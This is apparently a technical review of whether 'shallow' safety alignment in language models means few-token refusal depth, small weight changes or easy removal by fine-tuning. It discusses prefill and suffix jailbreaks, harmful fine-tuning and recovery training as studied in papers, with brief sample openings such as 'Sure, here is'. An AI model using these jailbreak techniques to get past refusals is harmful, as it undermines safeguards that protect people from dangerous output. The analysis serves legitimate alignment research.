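# Whether token depth, weight-change size and removability measure the same depth of alignment

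## Three ways of calling alignment shallow

Developers give language models safety alignment training so that they refuse harmful requests but still answer ordinary ones. Researchers have often called the effects of this training shallow, but they have meant different things by the word. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023, was asked for detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house. Its response began with "I cannot fulfill your request" and was 325 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

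That refusal could be shallow in three ways, even though it looks firm. Safety training may have changed only the opening words, so that the model would have given the instructions if its response had begun differently. The training may have barely changed the network's weights. Or a little more training may be enough to remove the refusals. Researchers can test the first possibility by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to the same text, the second by subtracting one set of weights from another, and the third only by training the model further.

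### How a model comes to refuse

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it takes in everything so far, meaning the user's request and its own response up to that point, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods described here, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

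P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Every token depends on the ones before it, so once a response opens with "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is likely to follow. An opening such as "Sure, here's a detailed guide" makes quite different text likely. Anyone who controls the software can supply that opening and let the model continue from it, a technique researchers call a prefill.

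The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights. Llama-2-7B has about seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights using batches of examples. For each batch, a program works out whether to raise or lower each weight to improve the model's score on those examples, then changes all the weights slightly. Each such update is a gradient step.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which works poorly as an assistant. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, followed by unrelated text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling act and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which adds further training to the base model, named Bush, gave his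 dates in office and stopped.

The further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and continue the next-token training on these pairs. Next comes preference tuning, which trains the model on judgments about which of several responses is better. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in this order, first on human demonstrations and then on human rankings of the model's outputs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

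Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older form of preference tuning. People compare pairs of responses to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for diverging from its original version.

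*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO trains directly on the pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

The drift penalty in RLHF uses a quantity that also turns up in measurements of token depth, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token it is

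KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

summed over all tokens x. Suppose that an aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of its response and "Sure" a probability of 0.1, while its base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15. If the two models agreed exactly it would be zero. The penalty therefore discourages large changes in what the model outputs. It sets no direct limit on how far the weights may move, and it has no term for what later training might do to them.

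In this report, an aligned model is a base model that has gone through this whole sequence. The sequence has grown since Llama-2-7B-Chat. Lambert describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, and reports that developers have dramatically increased the computing power they use after pretraining since late 2024. A result about an aligned model from 2023 may therefore not hold for one from 2026.

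Researchers measure refusal by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues used a list of 330 requests called HEx-PHI, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully under a stated condition, such as after a prefill or further training. The rate also depends on how responses are scored. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of responses that contain no recognizable refusal phrase and the share that another language model judges to be unsafe compliance. A rambling non-answer would raise the first figure but not the second.

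### Outputs, weights and further training

Token depth is how many tokens into its response to a harmful request the aligned model still behaves differently from its base model. Weight-change size is how much training changed the weights. Researchers measure it as the norm of the change (its overall length), the share of weights that changed, or the rank of the change (the number of independent directions in which it acts). Removability is how little further training it takes to undo the refusals, measured in examples, gradient steps or compute.

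Token depth describes a model's outputs, weight-change size describes its weights, and removability describes how it responds to more training. Alignment counts as shallow when token depth is low, the weight change is small, or removability is high.

The measures also differ in how specific they are to safety. Researchers measure token depth on harmful requests and judge removal by whether refusals disappear. Weight-change size is less specific, because the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's weights includes everything the training changed, such as the ability to hold a conversation. Unless researchers isolate the part that produces refusals, a large weight change may have little to do with safety.

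The three are easily conflated in the literature. On removability, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that further training can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, though less than when the data are harmful. Qi and colleagues then proposed low token depth as a likely reason, and wrote of a "shared underlying issue" behind many known weaknesses of aligned models. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) traced refusals in Llama-2 chat models to about 3% of the weights. It suggested that this sparsity might explain why alignment breaks so easily and could even serve as a measure of that brittleness.

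That last suggestion assumes that the 3% of weights whose removal destroys refusal are the ones safety training changed, and that a behavior that depends on few weights is easier to train away than one that depends on many. The first assumption need not be true, and it would take an experiment to show the second.

*ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in long conversations, takes it as known that alignment is shallow in the token sense. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more careful in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. Some accounts hold that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations, and the two authors class these as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not as settled explanations.

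The distinction matters because people often take evidence for one kind of shallowness as evidence that alignment would not survive a large gain in a model's capabilities. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because none of the three definitions refers to capability.

### Depth in layers is something else

Researchers also use "depth" for position inside the network. A model computes each token through a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) found that the layers that matter most for recognizing malicious requests are in the middle of the stack. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights between models and found that layers 8 to 11, also in the middle, were especially important for refusal in two model families.

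Neither result bears directly on token depth. Every layer helps produce every token, so layer 8 contributes to both the first and the 325th token of the burglary refusal. Refusal could therefore be located in the middle layers whether it governs three tokens or three hundred. Layer position is partly connected to the weight measure, since a change confined to four layers leaves the other layers' weights untouched, but the size of a change and its location are still separate properties. *Localizing Safety Alignment* also offers the concentration of refusal in few layers as a plausible explanation of why alignment is brittle, but a map of the layers cannot confirm this hypothesis about removability.

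### What "measuring the same thing" could mean

Token depth, weight-change size and removability are defined differently enough that the same model could be shallow by one measure and deep by another. Changing a few weights in one layer can affect the calculation of every token, so a small weight change could produce a large token depth. A small change can also be hard to reverse. For example, resetting a password alters only a few bytes, but someone who doesn't know the old password may struggle to restore it.

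A broader definition might still cover all three, and there is a precedent. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which dates from 2023, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it mainly which format to use. Its supporters pointed variously to the few examples that adaptation needs, the few weights that it has to change, and the fact that a good prompt sometimes does the job with no training at all. (Lambert thinks the hypothesis wrong as a general account, on the ground that heavier training after pretraining improves reasoning as well as style.) Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, observed that these arguments look unrelated and proposed a common unit for them, the length of a computer program. For a task T, a target score δ and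 a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }.

A small training set, a small weight update and a short prompt can each make up most of a short program, so each gives an upper bound on C. These bounds are all measured in bits but need not be equal. No procedure can compute C exactly, and different methods turned out to be informative at different program lengths.

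Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and they deliberately wrote of "adapted" models to avoid confusion with safety research. The idea is also difficult to apply to refusals because, under the definition, the shortest program that makes a base model refuse can differ in length from the shortest program that stops an aligned model from refusing. The two programs start from different weights and have opposite goals, and removability concerns only the second.

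The three measures might instead have a common cause. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose that low token depth comes from a base model's existing tendency to continue a refusal once one has begun. Because of this tendency, the later tokens of a refusal leave little for training to correct, and the adjustments concentrate on the early ones. To explain all three measures, the tendency would also have to lead to a small weight change and easy removal, and each of these predictions would need a separate test. Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the basic notion, because harmful text inserted in the middle of a refusal can also make the response harmful.

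A weaker claim is that the measures are correlated across models. To test it, researchers would measure all three quantities on many aligned models and see whether the models that look shallow on one measure look shallow on the others. Pooling figures from separate papers is a poor substitute because, as Ulurmak and Kurban note, an attack's success depends on the number of attempts allowed, the evaluator and the attacker's assumed capabilities. A correlation could also arise because larger models, or models with more safety training, differ on all three measures for unrelated reasons. If every model in the sample had received similar training, there might be too little variation to reveal a real common cause.

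Finally, the measures might be linked so that changing one changes the others. An experimenter can test this by deliberately changing one and checking another. For instance, one way to increase token depth is safety recovery training, which teaches a model to return to a refusal after a response has begun harmfully. The experimenter can then fine-tune the model on harmful examples and see whether its refusals last longer than they would have without the recovery training. This kind of evidence is most useful to a developer who wants refusals that are hard to remove, because it concerns what would happen if they trained the model differently.

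Recovery training increases token depth, but it also gives the model extra examples of refusals and changes its weights again, and any of these might explain a gain in durability. A fair comparison needs a second model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary refusals. Even if greater token depth does make refusals harder to remove, some other method might make them durable without changing token depth.

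## Token depth: how far into a response safety training reaches

Researchers infer token depth from the shape of a curve because they can't measure it directly. They get the curve in one of two ways. In the first, they compare the aligned model with its base model, token by token, along a harmful answer. In the second, they give the aligned model the opening of a harmful answer and record how often it continues. The results usually support similar conclusions, but the two methods measure different quantities, and both depend on the text researchers feed in.

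### Two curves

The comparison starts with a harmful request x and a harmful answer y that somebody has prepared in advance. At each position k, both models receive the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and the researchers compute how far their predictions for the next token diverge:

D(k) = KL( P_aligned(next token | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(next token | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

Averaging D(k) over many requests and plotting it against k gives a divergence profile. Neither model generates text for this measurement. If the profile is high for the first few tokens and then drops, safety training changed the predictions mainly at the start of the response.

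In the second measurement, the aligned model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer as a prefill, then writes the rest. This measurement doesn't use the base model. The prefill curve shows the attack success rate as a function of k, where k = 0 means no prefill.

An ordinary safety test can miss what both curves show. Suppose a response consists of two choices: whether to open harmfully and, if so, whether to continue harmfully. Model A opens harmfully with probability 0.001 and then continues harmfully with probability 0.9. For model B, both probabilities are 0.03. Both models come from the same base model, for which the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9.

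| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no prefill | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Harmful answers, first token supplied | 90% | 3% |
| Divergence from base model, first choice | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| Divergence from base model, second choice | 0 | 2.10 |

Without a prefill, models A and B are equally safe. Someone who sent either model the same request a thousand times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Once an attacker prefills the first token of the response, model A gives a harmful answer nine times in ten, while model B almost never does.

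The profile and the prefill curve agree in this example, but they can disagree because divergence counts every difference between the models, including differences unrelated to safety. If an aligned model had only learned to write numbered lists, it would diverge from its base model deep into a harmful answer without being any safer. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) listed the tokens that a Llama 3 base model favored more than the aligned model did on harmful material. These were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

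The opposite error is to treat a low, flat tail in a divergence profile as proof that the model will continue a harmful answer. For example, an aligned model might have a 1% chance at every token of breaking off a harmful answer and refusing, while its base model has a 0.01% chance. The divergence would be about 0.036 per token, which would look like zero on a plot scaled to the values in the table. Yet over 300 tokens, the aligned model would break off 95% of the time and the base model 3% of the time.

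Neither curve has a natural cutoff. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the first tokens and about 0.5 at late ones. Whether the aligned model "still behaves differently" at 0.5 depends on the chosen threshold, so papers report curves and rarely a single depth.

### The evidence from Llama-2 and Gemma

The claim that safety alignment is only a few tokens deep comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested small Llama-2 and Gemma models in 2024. They first showed that most refusals open with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 requests from another list. Every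 refusal began with the token "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

To measure how much stock refusal openings reduce harmful answers, Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' responses with the same openings. With no prefill, the Llama-2 base model answered harmfully 68.6% of the time. The rate fell to 14.4% after "I apologize", 8.1% after "I am unable", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". The least effective of the five openings they tried reduced it to 16.4%. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%, depending on the opening.

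This makes sense, since a base model has been trained on a great deal of text in which someone declines to do something and then doesn't do it. Safety training could therefore produce refusals by raising the probability of a few opening words and relying on what the model learned in pretraining for the rest. The experiment cannot show that safety training worked this way. Training may have done a little more, because the aligned models gave no harmful answers after these openings, while the base models still gave some.

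The divergence profile is better evidence on that point. Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to all 330 requests, then measured the divergence between aligned and base models at each token of those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They concluded that the aligned models were probably using the shortcut.

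They then used the same answers as prefills. As the prefill got longer, the aligned models' rate of harmful answers climbed quickly from near zero to over 50%. These models resemble model A in the example above. The result also helps explain why some attacks succeed even when the attacker cannot write any of the response. An attacker can append a string of odd characters to a request, chosen only to make the model begin with "Sure, here is". If alignment were deep, changing the opening would not be enough.

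### The same position in different texts

A prefill curve depends on the prefills used. Llama-2-7B-Chat passed 50% when prefilled with answers from the jailbroken GPT-3.5. Bach and colleagues reported 23.0% for the same model, using the short affirmative openings from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. They also had people judge the responses, whereas Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bach and colleagues got 47.5% with the first four tokens of those openings and 90.1% with the full openings.

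Whether the latest text reads as an answer or a refusal matters even more than its wording. Lyu and colleagues took a genuine refusal, cut it off at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. In one of the paper's illustrations, the response starts by declining the request, and the inserted words are "To make a bomb, you can". A model in this state may be a hundred tokens into its response, all but the last few of them a refusal, yet it fails about as often as when the harmful text comes first. The number of tokens since the start of the response therefore doesn't decide the outcome.

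The divergence profile has the same weakness. If Qi and colleagues had measured it along refusals, it would probably have dropped after a few tokens for any aligned model, making Model B look shallow, because the base model also continues a refusal once one has begun. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) does compare aligned and base models along refusals, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote in response to harmful questions, but it does so to identify the tokens that account for the difference. It adds up each token's differences across all positions, which discards the information about depth, and labels the fifty highest-scoring tokens "safety tokens".

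Conditioning on harmful text is therefore the right way to study what happens after a refusal fails to start. But the aligned model would hardly ever write such text by itself, so the curves describe its behavior in situations that mostly arise when someone forces them.

### Why the opening absorbs most of the change

The simplest explanation for why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens is that the training data contain only refusals that start at the beginning of a response. As Qi and colleagues pointed out, people who write example refusals don't first write half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because it scores responses that the model produces itself. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to correct what it does there. Model A would get that far once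 in a thousand responses. Gu and colleagues add that the penalty for drifting from the original model favors confining the change to a few tokens.

Developers train on whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, but the later tokens don't change the model as much as the early ones. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is because the base model can already predict the later tokens. They call this tendency autoregressive consistency, which they define to mean that for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume that this holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

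A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. When supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a target token, the push on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push is 0.8 if the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.2, but only 0.01 if it gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfill your".

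Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let C be a limit on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. Then for every position t after t_c, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights satisfies

‖∇P(next token | x, y₁ … yₜ)‖ < C√(2ε).

If the base model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, a small change to the weights can hardly alter its prediction. The next proposition uses this to show that early tokens supply most of the gradient in supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A theorem then extends the result from one gradient step to many. Each step makes the model's predictions at late positions slightly less concentrated, but they remain concentrated enough for the argument to apply again, so they stay close to the base model's throughout training. The assumption that late predictions are concentrated also covers harmful answers, so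 training a model to open with "I cannot" barely affects what it would write in the middle of a harmful answer.

Two of the theorem's assumptions need a closer look. The first is that the base model is nearly certain of later tokens. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off well short of certainty. They note that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and they present the measurement as support for only a "soft" version of the assumption. But at 0.5, training still pushes on a token half as hard as it would if the base model had given that token almost no probability. A refusal also has far more late tokens than early ones, and three hundred half-strength pushes could outweigh five full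 ones unless they largely cancel out. The theorem explains an extreme case, but how much of the real pattern it explains is an open question.

The theorem's second assumption is that the learning rate, multiplied by the number of training steps and the largest gradient, stays below a certain value. This product caps the total distance the weights can move, so a small weight change is a premise of the theorem. Using the theorem to show that shallow outputs come with small weight changes would therefore be circular.

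Bach and colleagues also point to weak gradients at late positions, but explain them differently. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they have shorter chains of dependency, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes back through a longer context. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters responsible for them collect gradient from many terms of the objective. They call the result incomplete learning, because training has begun to change the model's preferences at late positions but has not finished.

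It isn't clear why the training signal should fade with position, as this account holds, because in the networks that underlie current language models the 300th token passes through the same number of layers as the first and has its own term in the training objective. Bach and colleagues define a gradient magnitude for each position, but their evidence consists of divergence profiles, counts of tokens that the base model favors, and attack results. The counts fit the account poorly. Bach and colleagues treat a high count as a sign of incomplete learning, yet on harmful material the count was higher at the first positions (about 45), where training supposedly worked best, than at later ones (about 35). They attribute the early figure to contention between the base and aligned models' preferences.

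Both accounts attribute shallow alignment to next-token training itself and imply that more training on ordinary refusals won't deepen it. The absence of refusals after harmful openings, which Qi and colleagues stressed, implies the same. Lyu and colleagues in effect tested this when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on plain refusals as a baseline. With prefills of 25 to 100 tokens, the model still answered harmfully 75% to 84% of the time.

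Putting a surprising token late in a response could separate the two accounts. An unexpected refusal at token 80 should produce a large gradient if predictability weakens the signal, but a small one if position does. Safety recovery training places refusals at such points, and Qi and colleagues found that it raises the divergence from the base model at greater depths. That favors predictability, at least over the first hundred tokens or so. Measuring the gradient for the same refusal sentence at token 1, token 100 and token 1,000 would be a more direct test.

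In another experiment, Bach and colleagues adjusted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's token scores as it generated text. They lowered the score of each token that the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models, which exaggerates any difference between them. After a four-token prefill, harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than a point or two. The result suggests that the small differences remaining after the opening still pushed the model toward safety but were too weak to change the output by themselves. It doesn't show how the gap arose, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than Bach and colleagues claim.

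### Longer prefills and newer models

Llama-2 and the first Gemma models are old, and developers have had time to respond. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and nine open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They needed long harmful answers, which well-aligned models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it complied with every request on four lists. They used the first part of each answer, which averaged over 3,500 tokens in full, as a prefill and checked whether the tested model produced a stock refusal phrase in its next 50 tokens.

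A prefill of 25 tokens cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%, for gpt-oss as well as for older models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens, and its rate fell to roughly 0–15% as the prefills approached 2,500 tokens. The method somewhat understates the models' safety, because a model with a 1% chance of breaking off at each token would do so within 50 tokens only about 40% of the time, and a response without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful. But these limitations don't easily explain refusal rates this close to zero, and newer models still had the problem as of 2025.

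Zhang and colleagues then found a way to restore the refusals without retraining. Chat software marks the start of each model turn with a few special tokens. When the researchers inserted these tokens in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often stopped and refused. With a 500-token prefill, Gemma-2-9b-it refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of the four lists. Inserting the tokens raised its refusal rate to between 79% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to 90% or more at every depth. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1.

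The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless conversations using a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at every token and uses in predicting the next one. The classifier read only the hidden state at one of the inserted tokens. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on conversations held out from training. In the prefill tests, it flagged nearly 100% of harmful answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, even for the DeepSeek model. A classifier that read the hidden state at the last ordinary token did much worse.

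Such a model is shallow in its outputs, since someone who supplies 25 tokens gets the harmful answer. The network's ability to classify that answer correctly doesn't prevent the harm. But the finding does count against the idea that a model can no longer detect harmful content once it has started producing it.

The internal signal is not good evidence of a hidden layer of alignment, for at least two reasons. First, a model can recognize harm without declining to cause it. The same classifier might work on a base model, which has read enough to recognize a bomb recipe. If so, the signal comes from pretraining, and safety training added only the connection between recognition and refusal. Second, the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the jailbroken GPT model's writing. That model produced both the harmful training examples and the prefills in the main test, while the harmless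 examples came from other collections. Authorship can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also caught most harmful answers that the tested models wrote themselves under other attacks. On Gemma-2-9b-it, those attacks succeeded 76.5% of the time on average without the classifier and 2% with it.

The restored refusals can be read in a similar way. The inserted tokens mark the start of a new turn, which is where training taught the model to refuse. The model then generates a second set of first tokens, with the harmful text already in its context. The experiment shows that refusal depends heavily on that marker, which is a form of shallowness. It also shows that being 500 tokens into a response does not in itself prevent the model from refusing.

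The signal survived some further training. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it on ordinary instructions for 1,000 steps, the classifier still flagged over 99% of answers that followed 100-token prefills. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it flagged about 90%. The classifier held up less well against attacks that work through the prompt. After 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the automated attack AutoDAN got past it half the time, compared with 2% before.

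### Where a reasoning model's answer begins

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For these models, "the first few tokens" can mean the start of the reasoning, which may be as bland as "The user is asking about", or the start of the answer, perhaps a thousand tokens later. The two positions can matter for different reasons, and a prefill can target either.

An attacker who writes the start of a model's answer may bypass its reasoning. Bach and colleagues tried such prefills on Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers. It gave harmful responses to 369 of 384 requests, a higher rate than any of the three non-reasoning models they tested. It deliberated about safety in 145 cases, but 136 of those responses were still harmful, typically because the deliberation came after the harmful content.

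Completing the reasoning normally doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks the internal signal for refusal through the reasoning of several partly aligned models. The signal stayed high during the early reasoning and dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning and lead into the answer. This is compatible with Any-Depth Alignment's finding that similar special tokens were the best place to find a safety signal, because a model can recognize harmful content without refusing. The classifier in Any-Depth Alignment had learned to detect harmful content, while the signal here concerns whether the model will refuse.

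In these models alignment fails late, after the model has already reacted correctly, so looking for an early spike in divergence from the base model, starting at the first token, would describe them badly. *ShallowDefend* gives an example of a different profile. Its model learns to write an assessment of the user's intent and then a decision before it responds. The divergence is spread over the whole assessment and gradually shrinks once the model has stated its decision.

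Such a model is deeper than Llama-2-7B-Chat by a simple count of tokens, but that doesn't show it is harder to subvert. The paper presents the design as removing the single point of attack that a refusal prefix creates, but the response still depends on a short decision field. One test would be to supply a complete assessment that ends in a favorable decision and see whether the model complies. If it does, the vulnerable tokens have moved from the beginning of the response to the middle. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which studies how decisions to refuse or comply emerge during reasoning, describes itself as a first step toward understanding how attacks interact with models that think before answering. A token depth reported for these models means little without stating who wrote the reasoning and where the counting began.

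## Weight-change size: how much of the network preference tuning alters

Measuring weight-change size takes a model's weights from before and after training, so most of the evidence comes from models whose developers published both. For each matrix of weights in the network, researchers calculate

ΔW = W_after − W_before.

Comparing a seven-billion-weight model before and after preference tuning gives seven billion differences, one per weight. Papers that call the change small have summarized these differences in at least four ways, which can give conflicting results.

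### Four quantities called small

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It tends to be larger for networks with more weights, so comparing models fairly requires dividing it by the norm of the original weights.

Update sparsity is the share of weights that training left unchanged. It ignores how far the other weights moved.

The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions it contains. If every row is a multiple of a single row, the rank is 1, however many entries are non-zero. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have a rank of up to 4,096.

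Suppose that training changes a 4 × 4 matrix in one of two ways, where e is a small number:

| | e on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | e everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 2e | 4e |
| Weights changed | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Rank | 4 | 1 |

The diagonal change is smaller than the uniform change by norm and by share of weights, but larger by rank. It adds a little of each input to the corresponding output, so it passes on four separate pieces of information. The uniform change alters every weight, but it only adds the same multiple of the four inputs' sum to every output.

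The fourth quantity is the lowest rank to which developers can confine training and still instill the behavior. They usually confine it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W_after = W_before + BA.

LoRA's weight change is the product of two matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so its rank can't exceed r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, although the change will usually alter every entry. Unlike the other three quantities, this one doesn't describe any particular change, because unrestricted training may use thousands of directions for a behavior that would have fitted into one.

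For refusals, a low rank seems to be enough. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, trained two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on about 11,500 conversations in which a model had responded safely to an attempt to provoke it. Before training, 53% to 62% of the models' test responses were safe. Ordinary LoRA of rank 16, which trained about 0.2% as many numbers as the models have weights, raised this to 87.6% to 92.4%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 89.2% to 92.8%. LoRA was never more than two points behind full fine-tuning on this test and was slightly ahead on one of the three models, although the paper describes it as consistently worse for safety, and it did lag on harmful requests from a different source. When Wang and colleagues started B from directions inside the network that they had linked to safety,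 the LoRA models reached 96.8% or more and beat full fine-tuning on all three.

### Few weights, nearly every direction

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the published weights of open models before and after a stage of training. Preference tuning or reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO, for example, left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tülu 3 70B.

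These sparse updates were nearly full-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues computed ranks for four models and found that the average update matrix had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. The changed weights were also spread fairly evenly through the network, except that the layer normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, hardly changed. The common description of alignment updates as "small and low-rank" is therefore wrong for these models if rank is counted exactly.

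To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with those weights frozen. Test scores were equal or better. The share of weights that ended at the same values as in the original run was 94.0% for DPO and 90.5% for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Which weights changed was also partly repeatable. Two DPO runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

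The figures cover only part of alignment. The 81.4% for Tülu 3 8B compares the model after DPO with the model just before it, which had already had supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning often includes the first training on refusals, and here it altered roughly nine in ten weights, so the weight change is dense when measured from the base model, as token depth is. The figures also do not isolate safety, because some of the models were trained only on mathematics and others on general preferences about responses.

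The updates may be sparse because of the training data rather than preference tuning. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model on correct answers it had written itself, about 91% of its weights stayed the same. DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% unchanged. They argue that a model needs little adjustment to produce text it already finds likely. Lyu and colleagues gave a similar reason for the weak training signal late in a refusal. The penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference, since 69.8% of weights were unchanged with it and 68.8% without.

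The evidence about data is limited, though, because several of the comparisons used models that other groups had trained, possibly with different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each gradient step moves the weights, and it strongly affects the count.

### What rounding hides

Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculated in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that, near a weight of size |w|, bfloat16 cannot register a change smaller than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, and a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 0.000003. At that rate, a weight of 0.01 would have to move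 in the same direction for about 13 steps before its stored value changed.

The small updates can still accumulate in the 32-bit copy of the weights that training software often keeps, but the model runs on the 16-bit version. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed exactly the same.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats within a single reinforcement learning run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They recorded the average share of weights that changed from one update to the next:

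| Number format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16-bit, finer precision than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

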